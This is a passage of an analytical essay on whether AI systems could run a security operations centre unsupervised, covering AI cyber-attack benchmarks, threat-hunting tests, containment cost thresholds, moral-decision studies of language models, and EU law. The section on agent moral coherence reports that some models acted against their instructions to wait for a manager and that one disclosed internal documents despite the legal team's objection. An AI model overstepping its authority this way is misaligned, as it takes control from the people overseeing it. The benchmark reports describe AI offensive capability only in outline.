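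Some of the work in a SOC offers valid cues. An intruder usually has to sign in somewhere, move between machines and reach the data, and these actions leave traces. Analysts may still develop skill even though the intruder is trying to deceive them, since Kahneman and Klein count poker and warfare among the environments where cues are valid despite great uncertainty. But attackers can change their methods once defenders learn to recognise them, so a cue may lose its value.

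The bigger problem is that analysts often don't find out whether they were right. An analyst who phones the clerk about a foreign sign-in learns within minutes whether the clerk made it. But when she closes an alert as harmless, she usually learns nothing more, and if she was wrong, she may not find out for months, if ever. Where one alert in 10,000 is linked to a real attack, she can dismiss thousands in a row without any skill and still be right nearly every time. If she decides that a whole class of alert is harmless and stops reading it, she will never see the case that would show she was wrong.

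Kahneman and Klein cite a review that found poor performance among experienced intelligence analysts. They did not study security analysts, whose work also involves hidden opponents. They add that skill can be uneven within one job, so auditors who are expert with accounts may be much worse at recognising signs of fraud. By the same reasoning, a security analyst who is excellent at triage may be mediocre at threat hunting, and you could not tell this from her confidence. Human intuition is therefore an uncertain standard for judging an AI system.

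Their paper also gives little support for replacing the hunter with a conventional algorithm. Algorithms often outperform people when cues are weak and the important event is rare, as with loan defaults. Triage has both features. But an algorithm needs a body of similar cases, a reliable measure of success and conditions that are unlikely to change, and a hunt for an attack nobody has described provides none of these. The two psychologists also wanted people to keep supervising any algorithm that replaced human judgement.

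They treat creative intuition as recognition too, but of a kind that only a few exceptional people manage. They illustrate it with a puzzle that asks for a word associated with "dive", "light" and "rocket". Few people quickly find the answer, "sky", but everyone can see that it is right. If creative intuition means finding patterns in memory that others overlook, it doesn't require a human, and a language model has been trained on far more text about past attacks than any analyst has read. But a threat hunter, unlike someone solving a word puzzle, often can't tell at once whether she has found the answer.

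### Forrester's argument that software lacks ingenuity

In *The “Autonomous SOC” Is A Pipe Dream* (2022), the Forrester analyst Allie Mellen argues that software could never recognise attacks nobody has described. People build each security tool for a purpose, such as detecting threats on laptops or finding anomalies in data, and she argues that this purpose limits what the tool can handle. Human attackers have no such limits. If an organisation protects its laptops, they will bypass the protection or attack something else, and if it collects the logs from every machine, they will find a vulnerable employee to exploit. She concludes that technology is "simply not capable of human ingenuity", that an attacker can always do something a tool's rules don't cover, and that only people can deal with him when he does.

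She anticipates the objection that a computer, Deep Blue, beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. She answers that chess has a finite set of rules that both players obey, whereas attackers like to break rules, especially the ones security products depend on. An undated companion piece, Forrester's *Stop Trying To Take Humans Out Of Security Operations*, is a little more cautious. It names communication, creativity and critical thinking as AI's blind spots, and says machines cannot replicate them yet and possibly never will.

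Part of Mellen's argument is that software monitoring laptops will not record a conversation in which somebody bribes an employee. This is true, but an analyst with only the same records would miss it too. The analyst's advantage is that she can phone people and ask questions, and an organisation could give an AI system some of the same access.

The rest of the argument, which concerns invention, is now dated. In 2022, automation in a SOC mostly meant playbooks and narrow detectors, which do only what their designers specified. Developers do not specify a language model's courses of action one by one, so experiments are needed to find out whether it can devise a new one. If software in general lacks ingenuity, software that attacks networks should lack it too, and attack is where researchers have tested AI most thoroughly.

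### AI systems as attackers

The evidence is strongest for finding unknown flaws, which the systems in DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge were already doing in 2025. More recently, staff at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, spent two weeks using several models to search a test copy of their own research platform. Working alongside the models throughout, the staff found and fixed several real problems, including a misconfiguration that would have let an attacker impersonate other users.

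Other tests leave the model to work alone. Help Net Security's *Scoring AI hackers when there is no answer key* (2026) describes FrontierCyber, a benchmark from the security company Irregular that gives models a goal on real phones, databases and networks with no planted flaws. Because nobody knows in advance what a successful attack would look like, Irregular hides markers in the systems, such as a uniquely named app on a phone. If a model that should see only the phone's browser mentions that name, it has probably got past a defence. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the OpenAI model consistently found and exploited serious flaws across a range of targets, though it did not succeed against fully hardened ones.

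AISI has also tested whether models can combine many techniques in one long attack. Its cyber range "The Last Ones", a simulated company network, requires 32 steps, which *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups into nine milestones, ending with the theft of data from a protected database. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 this Anthropic model became the first to finish the range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version had finished in 6 of 10 attempts. It was also the first model to complete a second range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

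These runs required considerable skill and persistence, but they are weaker evidence of invention because experts had designed the route through the network beforehand. The range also had no active defenders or defensive tools, and models were not penalised for actions that would normally set off alerts. AISI therefore said it could not tell whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system.

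AISI then built a harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger security controls and no planted route. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. On 1 December 2026, AISI announced that two models had solved it. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 it completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The fastest run took a little over five hours, but GPT-6.2 Astra's median was 15.4 hours, at a cost of $168.

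The models' method matters more for Forrester's argument than their speed. They received only a goal. According to AISI's technical report, quoted in Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026), they formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, combined what they learned from different systems, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not observed this behaviour in its earlier ranges. The institute calls it "original and experimental security research" in The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*.

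The test conditions limit what can be concluded from the result. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards and some of the protections built into Windows. A mistake in the network's set-up let the models reach internal systems that they should have had to break into first. The network was small and had no real users. Its machines ran automated protection, but there was no SOC to read alerts and nobody to respond. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said the test gave no evidence that a model could evade a capable security operations team.

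Even with these limits, software can go beyond what its makers specified. The models may only have recombined what they learned in training, but Kahneman and Klein say much the same about creative people. OpenAI's highest risk category for cyber capability covers this kind of invention. A model qualifies if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI placed GPT-6 Astra in this category in September 2026, but a model needs to meet only one of the two conditions, so the label does not by itself show that GPT-6 Astra can invent strategies.

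Mellen's point about chess was stronger. A network has no agreed rules, but in Zero Energy, as in chess, it was clear what counted as winning. The models had to recover one particular secret.

### Why the attacker learns faster than the hunter

An attacker who tries an exploit finds out almost immediately whether it has given him new access, and if it fails, he has lost a few minutes and can try something else. This is close to the rapid and unequivocal feedback that Kahneman and Klein require. It also suits training AI systems, because a developer can have a model attempt a task thousands of times and automatically reward successful attempts.

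Suppose instead that the hospital's analyst had found an innocent explanation for all 41 sign-ins. She could not have told whether the network was clean or she had searched in the wrong place. How much an empty result should reassure her depends on how good her search was. Let *p* be the probability before the hunt that an attacker is present, and *d* the probability that the hunt would find him if he were. If the hunt never mistakes harmless activity for an attacker, the probability that one is present after the hunt finds nothing is:

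p(1 − d) ÷ [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)]

Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance of an attacker before a hunt, and the hunt finds nothing. If it would have found an attacker nine times in ten, the chance falls to about 0.5 per cent. If it would have found one only one time in five, the chance falls only to 4 per cent. The analyst sees the same empty result in both cases and does not normally know *d*. An AI hunter would have the same problem. One of the triage agents that Tsegai and colleagues tested nearly always took an empty search as proof of innocence.

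An organisation can estimate *d* by having a friendly team stage an attack and checking whether the hunters find it. This gives the hunters clear feedback, but only about attacks the team thought of.

Attackers trying to stay hidden face a similar problem, because when nothing happens they can't tell whether nobody has noticed them or somebody is quietly watching. This may be one reason Irregular found that evasion scores barely rose between two OpenAI models, from 51 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 52 per cent for GPT-6 Astra, while scores for finding and exploiting flaws rose from 85 to 100 per cent. The evasion tasks may simply have been harder to improve on, but the difference matters to a SOC because its work depends on attackers leaving something to notice.

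### Does skill at attack carry over to defence?

Some skill at attacking clearly carries over to defence. A model that can find an unknown flaw in somebody else's network can find one in its owner's, as happened at AISI, and the defender can test the discovery just as an attacker would. Knowing how attacks work should also help a model think of hypotheses for a hunt. It is less clear whether the model can then recognise an attack in the logs.

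Kassianik and colleagues compared the two skills by running the same kind of agent on attack and defence tasks. In each of the 39 attack tasks, the agent had to break into a prepared system or solve a related puzzle to recover a hidden piece of text. The 31 defence tasks were questions about a defaced website and a ransomware attack at a fictional company, taken from a public contest run by Splunk, a maker of SIEM software. The agents could search the company's logs and look up outside information, and each task had a spending limit.

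| Model | Attack challenges solved | Points earned on investigation | Points earned without access to the logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 94% | 81% | 55% |
| Kimi K3 | 86% | 87% | Not reported |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 86% | 73% | Not reported |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76% | 94% | 50% |

The best attacker in this table was not the best investigator, but the two skills are related. Kimi K3 did well at both, and GLM 4.7 Flash, one of the weaker models tested, did badly at both. The investigation scores may overstate ability because the contest dates from 2017 and its answers are public. Some models could earn half the points without looking at any evidence, as the last column shows. Refusals also make the attack scores harder to interpret. Claude Fable 5 refused every attack challenge, so its score of zero doesn't measure its ability.

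Raising the spending limit helped DeepSeek v4 Flash more on the attack challenges than on the investigation. When the limit for each attack challenge rose from $0.80 to $2.10, the share it solved rose from 76 to 86 per cent. Doubling its limit on the investigation from $2.10 to $4.20 raised its score only from 73.0 to 73.9 per cent, a difference that could easily be chance. Claude Opus 4.8 earned the highest investigation score with 603 searches and other tool calls, compared with more than 4,400 for DeepSeek. Kassianik and colleagues explain that extra money gives an attacking agent more chances to recover from false starts, whereas an investigating agent often spends it on further searches after missing the important clue.

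That explanation fits the difference in feedback, since an agent can see that an exploit has failed and try again, but gets no such signal when it overlooks a clue. GPT-5.5 is an exception to the pattern. It gained 6.9 percentage points on the investigation from being allowed to spend more than $0.80, but only 2.6 on the attack challenges, most of which it had already solved cheaply. The investigation was also easier than a real hunt, because every question had an answer and an agent that got one wrong could receive a hint and try again.

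### Tests of open-ended hunting

In *Cyber Defense Benchmark*, Chona, Kozlov and Kumar (2026) removed the guiding questions. They assembled 26 simulated campaigns from recordings of 105 real attack procedures, changing the times and names so that a model could not rely on having seen the originals. In each campaign, the agent received a database of 75,000 to 135,000 Windows log records. It had to query the database, identify the malicious events, and submit the exact time of each.

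All five models did very badly. Claude Opus 4.6, the best of them, identified an average of 3.8 per cent of the malicious events, and no model found every malicious event in any run. To meet the researchers' pass mark for unsupervised use in a SOC, a model had to find at least 50 per cent of the malicious events for every tactic. A tactic is a type of goal an attacker pursues along the way, such as stealing passwords or moving to another machine. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 50 per cent for 5 of 13 tactics, and the other four models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, did not reach it for any.

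The 3.8 per cent figure probably understates how well the models would do in practice, because a hunter needs only one convincing discovery to start an investigation. The score for individual tactics also suggests that Claude Opus 4.6 did much better on some parts of an attack than its average implies, presumably parts that produced few events. Even so, it missed more than half of the events for eight tactics.

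The test was also easier than the real problem in another way. The researchers used Sigma rules, a public format for describing signs of an attack, to help decide which events were malicious, so the models were looking for techniques that somebody had already described well enough to write a rule. Failing this test is a bad sign, because even a model that passed it might not recognise something new.

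Black Hat MEA's *Why AI isn’t ready to replace cybersecurity jobs* reports a larger test on the benchmark by Simbian, the security company that developed it. None of the 11 models passed, across more than 880 runs. Each hunt allowed only 50 queries for 100,000 records, although choosing queries carefully is part of a hunter's skill.

Simbian sells AI for security operations, so it benefits if models fail on their own and succeed inside its product. In SecurityBrief it says that models need a "sophisticated harness", meaning software that organises their work and supplies outside information, and that it has reached 95 per cent accuracy in customers' networks with such techniques. Experience with AIDA, the triage system that Tsegai and colleagues built, makes it plausible that better organisation helps a great deal. But accuracy in a working network is hard to interpret, because nobody has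 a complete list of the attacks there, and where almost every event is harmless, a system can be 95 per cent accurate without finding any attacks.

The models Chona and colleagues tested are also no longer the strongest. In April 2026, when they published their results, the best model could finish AISI's range in 3 of 10 attempts. Before the end of the year, two models were solving a much harder range every time. Hunting scores may have risen as well, though the difference in feedback is some reason to expect slower progress in hunting.

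### Staged attacks as a source of feedback

AI attackers could provide some of the feedback that hunters lack. In a simulated network, the organisers can record everything the attacker does, so a defending model could hunt through the logs, submit its conclusion and find out immediately whether it was right. It could repeat this as many times as its developers can afford. If the attacker can invent techniques, as the Astra models appear to, the defender would also practise on attacks that no person had thought of. Chona and colleagues built their benchmark in a form suited to this kind of training, although its attacks come from existing recordings.

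Researchers have begun to set AI defenders against AI attackers. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026), an attacking agent overran two simulated networks when nobody opposed it. *The Unfair Advantage in Cyber Defense*, by Mayoral-Vilches's company Alias Robotics, reports that the attackers' success rate fell to between 0 and 55 per cent once an AI defender was active. The company took part in the research and sells such systems. It describes the defender closing ports and changing rules during the attack. These measures can stop an intruder without anyone working out the intruder's plan, so the result supports automated defence more than automated hunting.

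An AI hunter could search continuously, a clear advantage over the hospital's analyst, who has two days for her search. This matters when the median attack on Zero Energy takes 15 hours. But an AI that never stopped searching would also keep producing suspicions. In the tests by Anand and colleagues, even the model that was best at tracing an attacker's movements produced more false alarms than correct findings. With no person to check its suspicions, the system would have to decide for itself which ones to act on.

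Practice in simulation would help least with telling an attacker from an employee. A hunter has to know what the employees normally do, and simulated networks seldom reproduce that well. Zero Energy had no real users, so a model trained there could learn a great deal about how intruders behave, but not about real employees' habits, such as whether an administrator works at night.

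## Moral decision-making: weighing the harm a response can do

Suppose the hospital's threat hunter is fairly sure that an intruder is using an administrator's account. She still has to decide how to respond, and almost anything she does could harm someone. A SOC faces several decisions of this kind, and a system running it without supervision would have to make all of them.

| Decision | Possible harm from acting | Possible harm from holding back |
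|---|---|---|
| Shutting down a hospital server | Staff treat patients without records or drug charts | Ransomware destroys the server and spreads |
| Reading employees' messages | Innocent employees lose their privacy | An accomplice stays hidden |
| Accusing an insider | An innocent person loses her job and reputation | A guilty one keeps her access |
| Telling customers of a breach | Customers panic, and the attacker learns that the defenders have noticed him | Customers cannot protect themselves |
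| Paying a ransom | The money funds more attacks, and the files may not come back | Services stay down for weeks |
| Acting on a third party's machine that the attacker has taken over | The owner, who never agreed to this, loses data or service | The attack continues |

### When a suspicion justifies containment

The simplest way to decide is to compare expected costs. Let *p* be the probability that an alert reflects a real attack, and let *C* be the cost of needless containment. Let *L* be the loss that containment averts if the attack is real, after subtracting the disruption that containment itself causes. The expected cost of containing something harmless is (1 − p)C, and the expected cost of leaving a real attack alone is pL. Containment is the better choice when pL is greater than (1 − p)C, which means when:

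p > C ÷ (C + L)

Suppose needlessly isolating a clerk's laptop costs $200 in lost work, and isolating it during a real attack saves $50,000. Isolation is then worthwhile if the probability of a real attack is above 200 ÷ 50,200, or about 0.4 per cent. The hospital should isolate the laptop even if 249 of every 250 such alarms are false.

Shutting down the server that tells nurses which drugs each patient is due would cost $2 million if there were no attack, mostly through delayed and mistaken doses. Ransomware would cost $3 million, because it would also stop the server and the hospital would have to rebuild it. A shutdown during a real attack would still cause the $2 million of disruption, so it would save only $1 million. The threshold is therefore 2 ÷ (2 + 1), or about 67 per cent, which means real attacks would have to outnumber false alarms by two to one for a shutdown to be justified.

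In the earlier example of an organisation with 3,000 alerts a day, about 9 per cent of the alerts that the system judged malicious were real. A 9 per cent chance that an alert is real is ample reason to isolate a laptop, but far too low to justify shutting down the medication server. The hospital's playbook likewise isolates the laptop at once but requires approval before any action on an important server.

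The rule assumes that the system must either contain or wait, but often it could check first. Suppose the probability of an attack on the medication server is 40 per cent. Shutting the server down immediately has an expected cost of $1.2 million, and leaving it alone has an expected cost of $400,000. If a 20-minute check would establish whether the attack is real, and the delay would add $150,000 of damage in a real attack, the expected cost of checking is only $60,000. A system that could ring the administrator and ask what he was doing would therefore often do better than one that could only contain or wait. Asking him for information need not be supervision, as long as the system does not need his approval to act.

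### Where the rule breaks down

The rule needs a trustworthy probability. A system is well calibrated if, for example, about 70 per cent of the alerts to which it gives a 70 per cent probability turn out to be real. Suppose a system was trained on alerts of which half were real attacks, and 99 per cent of those to which it gave a 99 per cent probability were real. In a SOC where one alert in a thousand is real, the same evidence justifies a probability of only about 9 per cent. Unless someone corrects for the difference, the system will still report 99 per cent.

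This error doesn't change the decision about the laptop, since both figures are far above the threshold. For the medication server, it leads to a shutdown that costs $1.7 million more on average than doing nothing. The hospital would also struggle to discover the error from experience, because it may consider shutting down that server only a few times in a decade.

Harm to outsiders is easy to leave out of *C* and *L*. Suppose $1.7 million of the $2 million cost of a shutdown falls on patients, and the hospital counts only its own $300,000. Patients would suffer the same harm if ransomware stopped the server, so *L* remains $1 million. The threshold drops from 67 to 23 per cent, so the hospital will shut the server down far too readily. But if an attacker uses a stolen hospital account to send convincing emails to other hospitals, a system that ignores those hospitals' losses will be too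 slow to lock the account.

Some harms are hard to treat as costs. Suppose one of 500 employees is helping a thief, and finding the accomplice would save $500,000. The system counts each unjustified look at an employee's messages as a $200 cost, so it will read them if the chance of guilt is above 0.04 per cent ($200 divided by $500,000). Each employee has a 0.2 per cent chance of being guilty, so the rule justifies reading everybody's messages. Raising the cost to $1,100 would prevent this, but only until the stolen data became more valuable. If employees have a right to privacy, it should not depend on how much the stolen data is worth.

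Few people think the right to privacy is absolute, however. European law lets employers monitor staff in some circumstances if the monitoring is necessary and proportionate. Judging whether it is proportionate involves weighing, but it also involves questions the formula leaves out: whether a less intrusive method would work, whether employees knew about the monitoring, and who will see the results.

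A high probability of guilt is not enough to decide whether to accuse someone. If an organisation with well-calibrated estimates dismissed everyone it thought 90 per cent likely to be guilty, about a tenth of those dismissed would be innocent. An accused employee should have the chance to answer the evidence, and her answer may include facts that the logs missed. An organisation facing a ransom demand already knows it has been attacked, but it still has to weigh its own recovery against the harm that paying could do to the attackers' next victims. Paying may also break the law if the attackers are under sanctions.

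Somebody also has to set *C* and *L*. A finance director, a ward nurse and a patient would probably put different values on a delayed dose. The company that sells the system also has an interest, since customers may blame it more for a missed attack than for an afternoon of disruption. If the hospital sets the values in advance, people have made the moral decision and the system only applies it, which is compatible with full autonomy. But no list of values will cover every case. For example, the medication server may matter more than usual one night because a neighbouring hospital has closed and sent its patients over. An unsupervised system would have to detect this and revise the value itself.

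### How language models handle moral choices

Experiments on invented dilemmas offer some evidence of how language models would weigh harms. *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared models with 285 people from a representative US sample on 22 dilemmas. The models were more altruistic than the people when self-interest conflicted with the greater good. When a moral rule conflicted with a better overall result, the models usually endorsed inaction, and did so more strongly than the people. The paper's second study, with 490 participants, found the same bias towards inaction. It also found that every model except GPT-4o tended to answer "no", so their advice could change with the phrasing of the question even when the action stayed the same.

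A preference for inaction is not necessarily a mistake. Many people think causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it, though the threshold rule treats the two the same. The tendency to answer "no" is harder to defend, because a model with this bias might answer "no" both to "Should we disconnect the server?" and to "Should we leave the server connected?" PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* reports that the models showed both biases in more natural cases too, and the human participants did not.

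A language model running a SOC would not necessarily be too passive. In OpenSec, the simulated attack described earlier, GPT-5.2 took containment action in every episode and usually contained something harmless as well. This doesn't contradict the results from written dilemmas, because the models and tasks differ. A model that advises against acting in a written dilemma may still act readily when its instructions list the containment tools, so a developer can't safely predict one behaviour from the other.

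Small changes in presentation also affect models' moral choices. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that these choices were highly sensitive even to relabelling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)".

Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) examined a more basic requirement in *Do large language models rank moral values?* To set *C* and *L*, a system must be able to place different harms on one scale. It cannot do this if it judges lost privacy worse than lost money, lost money worse than a delayed treatment, and a delayed treatment worse than lost privacy. Judgements that never form such a circle are called transitive.

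The researchers showed five models pairs of short stories, each describing a violation of a different moral principle, such as loyalty or sanctity, and asked which was worse. They used six sets of stories and presented each set twice, reversing the order within each pair the second time. Of the 60 resulting sets of answers, 36 fitted a single ranking if the answers had to match it at least half the time on each pair, but only 8 did if they had to match it nine times in ten. In 26 of 30 comparisons, reversing the order changed the ranking or the way the answers failed to form one.

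When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's answers over all the sets, the inconsistency disappeared. Four of the five models then appeared to share a sensible ranking, similar to most people's. For at least three of them, this averaged ranking matched none of the rankings from the individual sets. A developer who looked only at average scores could therefore wrongly conclude that a model had stable moral priorities. However, the researchers did not let the models reason before answering, and reasoning can change the result. People's moral choices can also depend on the order of the options.

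### Decisions with consequences and a deadline

Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, tested nine models as agents. One of their three scenarios is much like containment. An agent monitoring an industrial site detects a chemical leak, and an engineer asks it to enter a code that would trigger an intervention. The agent's instructions forbid this without a manager's approval, but waiting may let the chemicals escape. The researchers wrote the story in five wordings and at five levels of harm. At the worst level, the chemicals would poison a wildlife reserve and a nearby school. They ran each combination 100 times per model.

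They did not assume that either choice was right. Instead they gave each model a score from 0 to 1 for coherence, which combined four properties:

- Rewording the story does not change the decision.
- As the stakes rise, the decision shifts in one direction or stays the same.
- The model decides the same way when the same situation recurs.
- When new information makes one option better for everyone and the relevant authority permits it, the model chooses that option.

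On the chemical leak, four of the nine models scored at least 0.98. The models that did not already intervene every time intervened more often as the threatened harm grew, as the threshold rule requires when *L* rises. But the larger and better-known models were not always more coherent. GPT-5.4 scored 0.54 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.60.

Models that did well on the leak scenario did not necessarily do well on the others. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.99 on the leak but 0.21 when it had to decide how much to tell a customer about a financial company's use of data. In the worst case, rewording a story changed how often Claude Sonnet 4.6 took the action in question by 99 percentage points, and eight of the nine models shifted by more than 50 points in at least one case. A hospital could not assume that a system that was consistent about containment would be equally consistent about accusing an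 employee.

Three scenarios are too few to rank the models, as Libert and colleagues acknowledge. A model can also be coherent and still judge badly. Some models got high scores on the leak by siding with the engineer however small the spill, although their instructions told them to wait for a manager. In the financial scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.6 favoured openness so consistently that it insisted on giving a customer details from internal documents, even after the legal team said the documents contained errors and the customer asked to read the published policy instead.

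The evidence on whether models notice what matters morally is more encouraging. Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, asked eight models to list the morally relevant features of 1,000 short cases. They then added distractions, such as irrelevant details, emotional stories and unrelated chat histories. The distractions often changed how many features a model listed, but the meaning of the lists stayed much the same. By contrast, irrelevant detail misled models in earlier research, some of it by the same people.

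If both results hold up, models are better at identifying that a shutdown would harm patients than at weighing that harm consistently. In a SOC, even identifying the harm may be harder than in these tests. Each of the 1,000 cases included its moral features somewhere in the text, but a log entry for a connection to a server wouldn't show that forty patients depend on it. The system would need a record of what the server is for, or a way to find out.

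### Judging a system by its behaviour

Some philosophers doubt that a language model can make moral decisions at all, because it may have no understanding, intentions or concern for anyone. Brophy (2025), in *Black Box Deployed*, assumes that such systems are not moral agents but argues that this need not prevent their use. What matters is whether a system reliably behaves as a decent person would. He proposes ten criteria for judging this, and several apply directly to a SOC:

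- Moral concordance: the system's decisions fall within the range that people could reasonably defend, even if they would not all choose the same one.
- Context sensitivity: it notices the circumstances that matter, such as patients' dependence on a server.
- Normative integrity: it applies the same values across different situations.
- Metaethical awareness: it recognises when reasonable people would disagree or when it knows too little.
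- Moral imagination: it finds a good response to a situation its training did not cover, such as moving the wards to paper charts before a shutdown.

The other five are resilience to attack, trustworthiness, partial transparency, openness to correction ("corrigibility"), and the ability to work without constant oversight. The last two are hard to combine in an unsupervised SOC. Brophy wants people to be able to correct or retrain a system after an ethical failure, but somebody has to notice the failure first. He also says that tools for measuring many of these qualities are still too immature to guarantee good conduct.

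He considers the objection that simulated morality is fake, like an actor's portrayal of a virtuous character. He accepts the comparison but replies that an actor who always behaved virtuously would be good enough. He adds that people often justify their moral decisions after making them, so a system that does the same is not as different from us as it may seem.

The reply depends heavily on the word "always". An organisation can only test a system on a limited number of cases, and an unsupervised SOC will meet others. A system that responds to the morally important facts will probably go on giving good answers, but one that responds to wording that happened to accompany those facts in the tests may fail as soon as the wording changes. Researchers at Google DeepMind and several universities make this kind of argument in a *Nature* paper described by the University of Alabama at Birmingham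 (UAB). They say that evidence of why a model responds as it does would probably be the best evidence that it will behave reliably at scale, and that current tests do not supply it. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, in *Beyond Verdicts*, similarly warn that existing evaluations may not adequately assess the moral reasoning that real use demands. Both sides of the disagreement with Brophy care about behaviour, but they differ partly over how much past behaviour proves.

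### Who answers for a wrong decision

A system could make acceptable decisions nearly every time and still leave nobody accountable for its mistakes. Suppose an unsupervised system shuts down the medication server because of a false alarm, and a patient dies after missing a dose. The engineers never told it to do this, and the hospital's managers did not know it would. The system cannot meaningfully apologise, compensate the family or be punished.

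The philosopher Andreas Matthias named this problem the "responsibility gap" in 2004. He reasoned that people are responsible for what a machine does only if they can control it and predict its behaviour well enough. The maker and operator of a machine that learns may be unable to do this, so it would be unfair to blame either. He concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of what they do.

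In 2007 another philosopher, Robert Sparrow, applied a similar argument to autonomous weapons. He imagined one that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. The programmers may have warned that the weapon could choose the wrong targets, the commander did not choose this target, and punishing the weapon makes no sense. Sparrow argued that it is wrong to fight a war unless somebody can justly be held responsible for the deaths in it, so armies should not use such weapons. A SOC's decisions seldom kill people, but they can, as in the case of the medication server.

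The usual reply is that the organisation remains responsible because it chose to use the system. The hospital could not predict this particular shutdown, but it knew that the system could shut servers down and would sometimes be wrong. It is responsible for accepting that risk and for the limits and precautions it chose. Employers already have to compensate people for many of their employees' mistakes, even ones that no manager could have foreseen.

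This reply works better for compensation than for blame. A court can order the hospital to pay the family, but if the directors tested the system and took sensible precautions, perhaps none of them did anything wrong. That is less unusual than the argument for a gap suggests. Patients sometimes die even when surgeons operate with proper care, and we don't conclude that surgery is unethical. But the family can ask the surgeon what she decided and why. If nobody supervised the shutdown, the directors can explain why they bought the system but not why it classified that alarm as an attack.

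Responsibility can also be hard to assign when many organisations are involved. The hospital may have hired an outside company to run its SOC, that company may use another firm's agent, and the agent may run on a third firm's model. Brophy sets the question aside but thinks responsibility probably lies with designers, companies and regulators collectively. The parties can settle much of this by contract in advance, but they will need reliable records to apply the contract if something goes wrong.

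Making one analyst formally responsible would not solve the problem either. If the system makes thousands of decisions a day, she cannot check them properly, and she would take the blame for decisions she had no real chance to prevent.

### What European law requires

EU rules on cybersecurity, personal data and AI all bear on an unsupervised SOC. The EU's main cybersecurity law, the NIS2 Directive of 2022, applies to many organisations in important sectors, including healthcare. Article 20 requires their management bodies to approve cybersecurity measures and oversee how they are carried out, and allows national law to hold those bodies liable for failures. The article does not require a person to approve each containment action. But directors cannot pass their own duties to a machine, and they might struggle to show that they had overseen it if they let it run with nobody monitoring its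 decisions.

The law also partly settles when to disclose a breach. According to Standard Intelligence, an unofficial guide to the rules, NIS2 requires an early warning to the authorities within 24 hours of a significant incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) also requires an organisation to tell the people affected if a breach of their personal data is likely to put their rights and freedoms at high risk. Software could meet the deadlines, but it would still have to judge whether an incident was significant or a risk was high.

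Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Locking a clerk's account for an hour probably does not have such an effect, but suspending or dismissing her as a suspected insider threat very likely does. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Where an organisation relies on the contract or on consent, the person still has the right to obtain human intervention, to give her side and to contest the decision. Somebody must therefore be available to reconsider an accusation, even if nobody approved it beforehand.

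Adding a manager who signs whatever the system recommends may not be enough to avoid Article 22. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about credit scores, that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision if somebody else relies heavily on it. The security analysts in Bono's phishing trial relied heavily on an AI agent's verdicts of "harmless", and a manager might well rely as heavily on a score for suspected insiders.

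The EU AI Act requires human oversight only for systems it classifies as high-risk, and most SOC tools probably fall outside that class. One high-risk category covers safety components in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. *Recital 55 Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure* (ai-act-law.eu), an explanatory passage of the Act, excludes components intended solely for cybersecurity. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) limit the category to systems that directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure. *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a briefing on the draft by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, adds that the authorities must have designated the operator as a critical entity. The duties for this category apply from 2 December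 2027.

An autonomous SOC might test the limits of this exclusion. The European Commission's page of examples, *Critical Infrastructure*, describes an excluded system that monitors an electricity grid's networks for cyber threats. That system only alerts security staff, and it is separate from the equipment that controls the grid. A system that could disconnect that equipment on its own would be a different case, since a false alarm might cut off the power.

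The EU narrowed its definition of a safety component in July 2026. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), whether a system performs a safety function depends on the purpose its provider intends, which favours vendors who describe their products purely as cybersecurity tools. But the amended definition in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* still includes components whose failure endangers people's health and safety. A regulator could use that wording to argue that a tool able to shut off a power supply is a safety component, though the explanatory passage on cybersecurity supports the opposite reading.

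None of this would help the patients who depend on the medication server, because hospitals are not on the list of infrastructure in this category. The Act would probably not require the operator of the tool that shuts down the server to assign competent people to oversee it. The Act may matter more when a SOC investigates employees. McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight* lists monitoring and evaluating workers' performance and behaviour as a high-risk use. According to DLA Piper's *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*, a system can fall into the employment category even if a manager formally makes the final decision, as long as its output heavily influences how the employer evaluates workers. A tool that scores employees as possible insider threats could meet that description, and its operator would then have to assign competent people to oversee it.

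## Staying within its authority and resisting manipulation

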